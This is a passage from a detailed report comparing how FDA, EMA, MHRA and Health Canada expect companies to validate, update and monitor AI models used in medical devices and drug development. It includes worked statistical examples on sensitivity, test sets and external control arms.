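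| Count a change of treatment as a correct alert | PPV of 100% if oncologists treat everyone flagged | The tool gets credit for its false alerts |
| Study patients whose oncologists ignored the alert | Depends on whom they ignored | Oncologists probably ignore alerts for patients who look well |
| Run the tool silently before switching it on | PPV of 60% | Shows only how the tool performed at the start |

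Hiding alerts at random gives the best answer because it also shows whether the alerts help patients. Hiding them becomes hard to justify once there is good evidence that they help. But Abulibdeh and colleagues found such evidence for very few AI devices, so a random comparison would be ethical and is overdue for many tools.

A silent period is easiest to justify at a new hospital, since patients there weren't receiving alerts anyway. A company that adds a few hospitals each year could use their silent periods to keep checking the model. Correcting for treatment is better than ignoring its effect, as long as the company reports the full range of results.

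### Life cycle maintenance in the drug draft

In its January 2025 draft, FDA uses the term "life cycle maintenance" for planned work to keep a model suitable for its role while it is in use. The draft's main example is drug manufacturing. FDA also warns that some models are "self-evolving", meaning they adapt without human intervention, so a company has to check for unplanned changes.

The FDA recommends continuously monitoring a model's performance, with more oversight for riskier models. The company's plan should include the performance measures, how often the company will check them, and what would trigger a new test. The FDA wants the detailed plan kept at the manufacturing site as part of the site's quality system. If the model is specific to the product or process, the FDA also wants a summary of the plan in the marketing application.

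In FDA's risk example, an AI system checks vials of Drug B. If the factory installs brighter lamps, the images change even though the software and the vials don't. The manufacturer should evaluate the new lamps as a possible change to the model and, depending on the effect, repeat some steps of the credibility assessment. If performance changes, the draft says the manufacturer should report it to FDA under the existing rules for changes after approval. Checking the model is easier in the factory than in a hospital, because staff already measure the volume in a sample of vials from each batch. These measurements provide the correct answer quickly, and doctors' reactions don't distort them.

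Companies can also ask FDA in advance which changes will need a submission. To do this, they propose parts of the model as "established conditions", along with a plan for handling changes to them. The term comes from an international guideline on managing manufacturing changes. All of this is still draft advice.

### Predetermined change control plans

A device company usually needs a new submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets FDA review certain changes in advance, as part of the original authorization. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington, before any law covered them. In December 2022, the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a company doesn't need a new submission for a change consistent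 with a plan FDA has approved or cleared.

The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a final guidance from August 2025. It replaced FDA's edition of December 2024, the source of the details and examples below. Both recommend the same three parts:

- a description of each planned change and the performance it should achieve
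- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with criteria for passing
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and how the company will reduce the risks

The August edition also covers labeling, quality-system duties and the changes that still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The company plans to retrain the model with more data to reduce false alarms. Under its PCCP, sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained model passes the planned tests, the company can update the labeling, inform users and release the model without another submission.

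The FDA leaves the numbers blank. If the original sensitivity were 90% and the margin were two percentage points, the company would have to show that the new model's sensitivity is above 88%. A test with 200 true cases wouldn't be enough even if the model found 90% of them, because the 95% confidence interval would extend down to 86%. If the original 90% is treated as exact, the company would need about 865 true cases.

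Comparing every update with the original device prevents the gradual decline that repeated 510(k) comparisons could allow. Section 515C similarly requires FDA to compare a competitor's new device with the earlier device as it was before any changes under its plan.

In another version of the example, the company finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The plan covered only false alarms and sensitivity, so the company needs a new submission to advertise this ability. FDA applies a similar limit to software that analyzes skin lesions. A plan could let the company extend the software to more smartphones whose cameras meet set specifications, but it would need a new submission to use a heat-sensing camera or offer a version for patients.

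Updates can be the same everywhere or differ by hospital. FDA's ventilator example allows retraining for particular sites and a particular group of patients. The agency will also consider plans for models that update automatically, though it suggests that companies limit how much these updates can change the model. Automatic local updates would be the hardest to monitor because each hospital could soon have a different model.

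The plan is binding once FDA authorizes it. If a company departs from it, the device can become legally adulterated and misbranded, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. FDA recommends that the labeling tell users that the device has a PCCP and describe the updates made under it.

Developers can learn too much about a test set they use many times. If 20 retrained versions all had a true sensitivity of 90%, and their results on 200 positive cases varied independently, the best one would typically score about 94%. A company that released that version would wrongly think it had improved the model. FDA asks companies how they will prevent this. The safest way is to test the final version on new cases.

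In the 2024 edition, FDA also asks how the company will track adverse events for each update, notice worse performance in particular groups of patients and, if necessary, return to an earlier version. But FDA lets a company explain why it doesn't need a plan to monitor real-world performance. For a model that can miss a life-threatening condition, FDA should very rarely accept that explanation.

### When the vendor makes the change

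A PCCP works best when the device company controls its model. A company that builds on someone else's language model may not know when the vendor will change that model. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, FDA asks how companies could detect and respond to these changes. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes running the same test cases every night, a simple control that the consultancy first proposed to FDA in 2024. This can detect a change in the model much sooner than waiting for outcomes. If a new version gives different answers on 2% of charts, a fixed set of 200 has about a 98% chance of including at least one of those charts. If a language model's answers normally vary between runs, that variation would cause false alarms, so the company would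 first have to measure it. The test also can't detect a change in patients, since its charts stay the same.

### Why adverse-event reports miss a gradual decline

Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. This requirement works reasonably well when a pump stops or software crashes, but when a model slowly becomes less accurate, someone would first have to connect an individual patient's harm to the software.

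If a sepsis tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it misses 200 of every 1,000 sepsis cases instead of 100. To the doctor, each additional miss looks like an ordinary late diagnosis, because the tool doesn't sound an alert for most patients anyway. If staff reported 1% of the missed cases, reports would rise from about one to two per 1,000 sepsis cases, an increase nobody could distinguish from chance.

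Reports also don't include the number of patients the model was used on, so ten reports could come from 1,000 patients or from a million. A hospital that looks carefully for errors will report more of them than one that doesn't. In its guidance on PCCPs, FDA acknowledges part of the problem by asking how a company will track misdiagnoses that don't meet the criteria for an adverse event.

Recalls have the same weakness, since somebody has to find the defect before a company can correct or withdraw the product. A device may have no recalls because it performs well, or because no one has measured its performance since it went on sale.

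A model's failures can go unreported for years. Hospitals had been using the first Epic sepsis model for about three years when University of Michigan researchers reported how many cases it missed. They compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes, which any hospital with enough cases could have done earlier.

### AI in drug-safety surveillance

Drug companies must collect and assess reports of side effects after approval, which is called pharmacovigilance. Some now use AI for this work and can discuss it with FDA through the Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program. FDA's *CDER Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program (EDSTP)* describes the program as part of the drug center's efforts to learn where AI can best be used. FDA's Robert Ball said the program was meant for "mutual learning and discussion".

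FDA announced the program in June 2024. It is open to companies with an approved application and to universities, contract research organizations, software developers and others who support the industry's safety work, according to FDA's *Emerging Drug Safety Technology Meetings (EDSTM)*. In February 2026, FDA announced that it was sending the program's information collection to the White House budget office for review (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

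The program doesn't advise companies on whether they comply with the safety rules, so a company could describe its system in detail and still not know whether an inspector would accept it. That limits the program's value for the systems that matter most. A model might sort 20,000 reports a year, of which 1,000 describe serious side effects. At a sensitivity of 98%, it would miss 20 of those 1,000. If a newly approved drug causes symptoms that weren't in the model's training data, sensitivity might fall to 93%, and the model would miss 70.

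If staff read a random sample of 500 of the roughly 19,000 reports that the model had set aside, they would find about two of those 70. Before the decline, they would have found one or none. That difference is too small to reveal the decline, so the company should read more of the reports most likely to be misclassified, such as those about new drugs or those on which the model was unsure. The sample would then no longer be random, so the company would have to weight it to estimate sensitivity.

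### FDA's 2025 request for comment and what followed

FDA admits that its usual evidence is of little use for predicting later performance. In the 2025 request, it wrote that companies mostly evaluate AI devices with past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked manufacturers, hospitals and others for evaluation methods that already work at scale in patient care.

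The questions cover most of the scheme above. FDA asked which performance measures people use, where they get the data, how they combine automated checks with expert review, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance falls. It also asked about obstacles and incentives. The request was not guidance and proposed no new policy. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

As of December 2026, FDA appears not to have issued guidance based on the answers. Its next major document on the subject was the discussion paper of August 2026, which covers only generative AI. In it, FDA suggests three kinds of monitoring that companies could combine: repeating the benchmark tests from before authorization, having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for declining performance. According to Innolitics, FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory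 agents" could do part of this work. An AI supervisor could read every conversation, which clinicians can't, but it might have the same weaknesses as the device and miss its errors, so people would still have to check a sample of what it approved.

The FDA leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers, but Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals are the most likely to need them. She says that under the current quality rules for devices, a design change triggers new verification after release, but a generative model's performance can drift without a design change. The PCCP has the same limitation because it governs the changes a company makes to its model, not changes in the conditions around it.

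### Who should monitor, and who should pay

Manufacturers are the obvious candidates to monitor a model after authorization. They profit from the device, know how it works and are the only ones who can repair it. They can also compare many hospitals, so they could see that a problem affects every hospital that switched to a new record system. But hospitals hold the records of patients' outcomes, and a company has little incentive to look hard for evidence that its product has become worse.

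Some in the industry would accept more monitoring in return for less testing before launch. Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device companies, argues that a prelaunch study examines one version of a model in one population, and that a company must pay for the study before it has any revenue. Monitoring can catch failures that no one could predict from an earlier study.

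That is true, but it supports monitoring more than it supports testing less before launch. A company needs a few hundred true cases to tell a sensitivity of 80% from one of 90%, whether it collects them before or after launch. The model's mistakes in a test on past records harm nobody, but after launch some of the missed cases will be patients whose doctors relied on the tool. Replacing some of the testing before launch with monitoring makes most sense for low-risk tools, or for questions that only ordinary use can answer, such as whether doctors ignore the alerts.

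Hospitals have data on patient outcomes and know when they have changed a laboratory test or a treatment. The American Hospital Association has told FDA that gaps remain in monitoring AI devices after deployment and that oversight should depend on risk, according to the magazine 24x7. The difficulty is paying for the staff time. At the review speeds above, checking 100 alerts a month takes a hospital 10 to 19 hours per tool. A hospital with 50 such tools would need 500 to 950 hours a month, or about three to six full-time employees. A large academic center could perhaps afford that, but a small rural hospital couldn't, and it might have too few cases to learn much even if it could.

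A shared body could pool those cases. RAPS reported that at a November 2024 meeting, members of FDA's advisory committee suggested a central database for errors in generative AI devices, reports to manufacturers, and regular reviews of chat transcripts. Like adverse-event reports, a database of errors would lack a denominator, so it couldn't be used to calculate an error rate. A better design would be for hospitals to run the same calculation on their own records and send only totals, much as data holders do for Sentinel. Every hospital would then use the same definition of a correct alert, and patients' records would stay at the hospitals.

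The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants controls after launch to be proportionate to each device's risk. It also says FDA should set evaluation standards together with industry and standards organizations. Companies know which measurements are practical, but if they had the final say over alarm thresholds, they would have good reason to choose thresholds that rarely trigger an alarm.

The most sensible way to divide monitoring is for manufacturers to pay for it and remain legally responsible, for hospitals to supply outcomes and report local changes, and for an independent body to define the measures and pool the results. A fee based on how many patients a device is used on would spread the cost fairly, and small hospitals would get monitoring they couldn't provide themselves. Manufacturers would probably pass some of the fee on to their customers, who would get information they now either collect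 alone or do without.

Any such arrangement should also cover old versions of a model, since hospitals may keep using them for years after a replacement comes out, as many did with Epic's first sepsis model.

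## How European, British and other regulators assess the same evidence

To sell its drug across the European Union, the sponsor in the running example applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses the drug and advises the European Commission on whether to authorize it. The sponsor can submit the same records, language model and comparison as in the United States, but EMA asks for some different proof, part of which could take a year to collect.

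### Two kinds of risk

The main European document is the EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024). The paper is final, but it sets out considerations based on the agency's experience so far, and detailed guidance is still to come.

EMA uses the term "high patient risk" for AI whose errors affect safety, and "high regulatory impact" for AI that substantially affects a regulator's decision, for example by determining the main outcome of a late-stage trial. FDA's draft instead has a single rating for model risk.

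The EMA's categories suit health records better. The sponsor's language model poses low patient risk because it reads only past patients' notes, but it has high regulatory impact because its answers determine the comparison.

### Frozen models and new test data

EMA expects sponsors of pivotal trials, which provide the main evidence for approval, to freeze their models and data processing before they lock the database and learn who received which treatment. It does not accept models that keep learning during the trial. If a sponsor makes an unplanned change after opening the data, EMA considers the results post hoc and unsuitable as confirmatory evidence. Companies have more freedom when sorting side-effect reports, where they may use a model that keeps learning.

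An external control has no blinding, and its outcomes already exist, so the closest equivalent is to freeze the model before running it on the 400 study charts. If the vendor withdrew the frozen version halfway through, the sponsor could report the change to FDA as a departure from its plan, but EMA might no longer accept the comparison as confirmatory.

EMA is also stricter about test data. FDA asks for independent data, but for high-impact uses EMA wants a test on newly acquired data that represent the model's future use. Each test set may be used only once, so after its model reached a specificity of just 80% on 300 charts, the sponsor would need entirely new charts to test an improved version.

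This advice is awkward for an external control because the model will read only old notes. New charts can't have been in its training data, but they may describe newer scans and treatments. The sponsor should test both old and new charts and ask EMA how it would weigh the results. If the hospitals see 50 suitable patients a month, finding 300 takes six months, and following up the last of them takes another six.

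EMA prefers performance measures that are insensitive to how common the outcome is, and suggests the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. MCC is less stable than EMA implies. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it is 0.82 when 200 of 1,000 patients had a response but 0.60 when only 40 did. The sponsor should still report sensitivity and specificity, because it needs them to correct its progression rate.

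### Documentation and vendors' models

If a model is high-risk or high-impact and EMA hasn't qualified it, the agency may ask for the full architecture, the training data, the development and testing logs, and a description of the data processing. EMA prefers transparent models but accepts an opaque one if the developer shows that transparent ones don't perform well enough. A sponsor that uses a language model should therefore also test a simple written rule on the same charts.

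EMA also wants explanations of individual outputs whenever possible. Linking each "progression" label to the sentence in the patient record that it was based on would let a reviewer check the label, though it wouldn't show how the model reached it.

Models bought from third parties pose the most difficulty. When such a model has high regulatory impact, EMA expects its manufacturer to have provided the development details through a qualification procedure for that specific use. A company that sells a general-purpose language model has little reason to go through that procedure for one cancer outcome. FDA's draft is more flexible because it asks for information "as applicable".

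Privacy can limit what the sponsor does with its own model. EMA warns that large language models are particularly likely to memorize training data. If the sponsor trained a model on European patients' notes, it would have to assess whether someone could extract personal details from the model, and protect against that before moving the model to a less secure place.

### How EMA qualifies a method

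Like the FDA, the EMA can qualify a method for a defined use in drug development. A developer can first seek advice on which studies are needed, and later request an opinion based on the results.

EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists a new qualification opinion in medical imaging for AIM-NASH, software that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of a fatty liver disease called MASH. FDA separately qualified the software at the end of 2025, the first AI tool it had qualified, according to an FDA newsletter (2026).

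AIM-NASH analyzes images of tissue, not health records, so it is only a partial precedent. A trial can collect and prepare every biopsy in the same way, whereas doctors write notes in their own style and, in Europe, in many languages. A developer that wanted to qualify a language model for identifying cancer progression would have to show which hospitals, languages and cancers the model's results apply to.

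According to EMA, companies also raised endpoint assessment and the generation of real-world evidence with European regulators in 2025. These discussions took place in early meetings about new technology, so they don't mean that regulators accepted any method.

### DARWIN EU and the work plan to 2028

EMA also commissions its own studies of health records through DARWIN EU, a network of hospitals, registries and other data holders. As in FDA's Sentinel, the data holders convert their records to a common format, run the analysis themselves and share only the results. According to the consultancy IQVIA, a February 2026 report on EMA's studies showed that this work was still expanding.

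In the running example, EMA could use such a network to check how long similar patients usually survive on the older treatments. If the sponsor's past patients did much worse, EMA would have good reason to question how the sponsor chose them. But EMA couldn't easily use the network to check the language model, because data in a common format often leave out doctors' notes.

In March 2026, EMA and the national medicines agencies published a data and AI work plan for 2026 to 2028. *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, a review by the law firm Osborne Clarke, says the plan provides for guidance on AI in clinical development and drug-safety monitoring, and a roadmap for later guidance. IQVIA says the plan also covers data quality and the expansion of DARWIN EU.

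According to notes of a June meeting (EMA, 2026), officials were still preparing a concept paper on clinical development and aimed to complete the guidance in 2027. They expected to consult on the drug-safety guidance in spring 2027.

EMA's separate *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) also lists questions and answers on "synthetic covariates", which could cover the prognostic scores described earlier. It mentions ICH E23, an international guideline in development on using real-world evidence to assess effectiveness. E23 could eventually matter more to sponsors than either agency's AI guidance, since M14 covers only safety studies.

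### The ten joint principles

In January 2026, FDA and EMA jointly published ten principles for AI that generates or analyzes evidence about drugs. In short, EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) asks for the following:

1. AI that follows ethical and human-centered values
2. Validation, safeguards and oversight in proportion to the risk
3. Compliance with legal, ethical, technical, scientific, cybersecurity and regulatory standards
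4. A clear context of use
5. Experts in both the technology and its use, throughout the life cycle
6. Traceable records of data sources, processing and analytical decisions, with protection for sensitive data
7. Sound model and software design, using data that are fit for use
8. Tests of the complete system, including how people work with the AI
9. Scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation, for example to catch data drift
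10. Plain-language information about the AI's use, performance, limitations, data and updates

Under the principles, both agencies support some basic practices. A sponsor can define the context of use once, keep one record that traces each value to its source, and test its oncologists and language model together.

They don't specify how accurate a model must be, how to rate its risk, when to freeze it or what a vendor must disclose. They also don't commit either agency to accept a model that the other has accepted. Osborne Clarke notes that they aren't legally binding but expects them to influence what both agencies ask for. The agencies planned to publish a shared AI glossary in the last quarter of 2026, according to EMA. That would help clarify ambiguous words such as "validation".

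### EU rules for software in patient care

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Most uses of AI in developing and monitoring medicines fall outside that category, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026). The sponsor's analysis of old charts would probably fall outside it too, but data protection law would still apply.

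If the company sells the model to hospitals, the model may count as a medical device, which EMA doesn't authorize. Instead, independent organizations called notified bodies check most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. EU law has no counterpart to the US exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review, so a tool that shows oncologists relevant notes and treatment options could be exempt in the United States but need a notified body's certificate in the EU.

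An AI-enabled device that needs such a certificate is generally also high-risk under the AI Act. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that both sets of rules apply, though some low-risk, self-certified devices may not be subject to the high-risk duties.

The EU has postponed those duties through the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

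| Type of high-risk AI | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for devices may change again before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. The Council of the EU reported that the European Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027. Until the outcome is clear, a company should prioritize the evidence that device law already requires.

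### Britain and Canada

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is still writing much of its policy on medical AI. RAPS's *EMA researchers share regulatory research priorities for AI across the lifecycle* reported in June 2026 that the MHRA planned guidance on AI performance, on when software counts as a device, and on how companies should define the software's intended purpose. The agency also planned workshop reports on predetermined change plans and a test sandbox in London. In October, British and US officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

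MHRA offers sponsors joint advice on real-world evidence with NICE, which assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service. The two completed a pilot in May 2026 and extended the program to devices, IQVIA reported. A sponsor can therefore learn early whether a study that might satisfy MHRA would also satisfy NICE. FDA has no such partner because no single US body does NICE's job.

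Health Canada issued several device guidance documents in April 2026 that cover real-world evidence before and after a device goes on sale, including for machine-learning devices. One document covers terms and conditions on the licenses of class II to IV devices, which let the regulator make a particular license conditional on further evidence. This is the clearest substantive difference from FDA, whose special controls for sepsis tools apply to every device of that type.

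### The same external control at FDA and EMA

Neither FDA nor EMA has final guidance on external controls. FDA has had a draft since 2023. EMA's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) acknowledges that Europe lacks specific guidance. EMA planned to discuss a draft in the last quarter of 2026 and adopt a final version by mid-2027.

| Issue | FDA | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the language model | High if its labels alone determine the result | High regulatory impact, low patient risk |
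| Change of model version | Report it as a departure from the plan | May make the result post hoc |
| Test charts | Independent, perhaps from another health system | Newly acquired, representative and used once |
| Model bought from a vendor | Details "as applicable", in proportion to risk | Vendor expected to go through qualification |
| Patient-level data | Wanted, so reviewers can rerun the analysis | A topic for the planned paper |

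The choice of past patients could matter more than any of these differences. Suppose 300 of the 400 come from US hospitals and 100 from European ones, where a more effective older treatment is common. Suppose also that the cancer progressed in 64% of the US patients and 48% of the European patients, or 60% overall, compared with 52% of patients in the trial.

Compared with the older treatments given to all 400 past patients, the new drug looks eight percentage points better. It looks 12 points better than the older treatments at the US hospitals but four points worse than the older treatments at the European ones. FDA would want to know whether the comparison applies to US patients, and EMA would ask the same about Europeans. With only 100 European patients, the 95% confidence interval for their progression rate runs from about 38% to 58%, so EMA couldn't tell whether the drug was better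 or worse. The sponsor would need more European records, because a better language model wouldn't make up for having so few patients.

Even the 12-point advantage would probably be too small to convince FDA. The effect was much larger for Zycubo, which FDA recently approved for Menkes disease, a rare genetic disorder. FDA reported that nearly half of the children treated soon after birth lived beyond six years, while none in the untreated external group did. EMA hasn't yet set out its own criteria, but it would probably find a modest effect no more convincing than FDA would.

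The sponsor should get patient-level data even if EMA turns out to accept totals. After approval, national bodies in Europe assess how much a drug adds to existing treatments. One of them, Germany's IQWiG, argued in its *Submission of comments on Draft Concept Paper* (2025) that reliable adjustment for confounding is possible only with data on individual patients.

A single plan could meet most of both agencies' requests. The sponsor would choose a model it can run on its own computers, freeze it before opening the study charts, and start collecting new test charts while the trial is still enrolling. Having oncologists decide the outcomes would reduce the model's influence, which both agencies consider when judging risk. Before the trial begins, the sponsor should ask EMA whether this plan would be enough if nobody can supply the model's original training data. If EMA says no, the sponsor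 would still have time to have oncologists read all 400 charts without the model.
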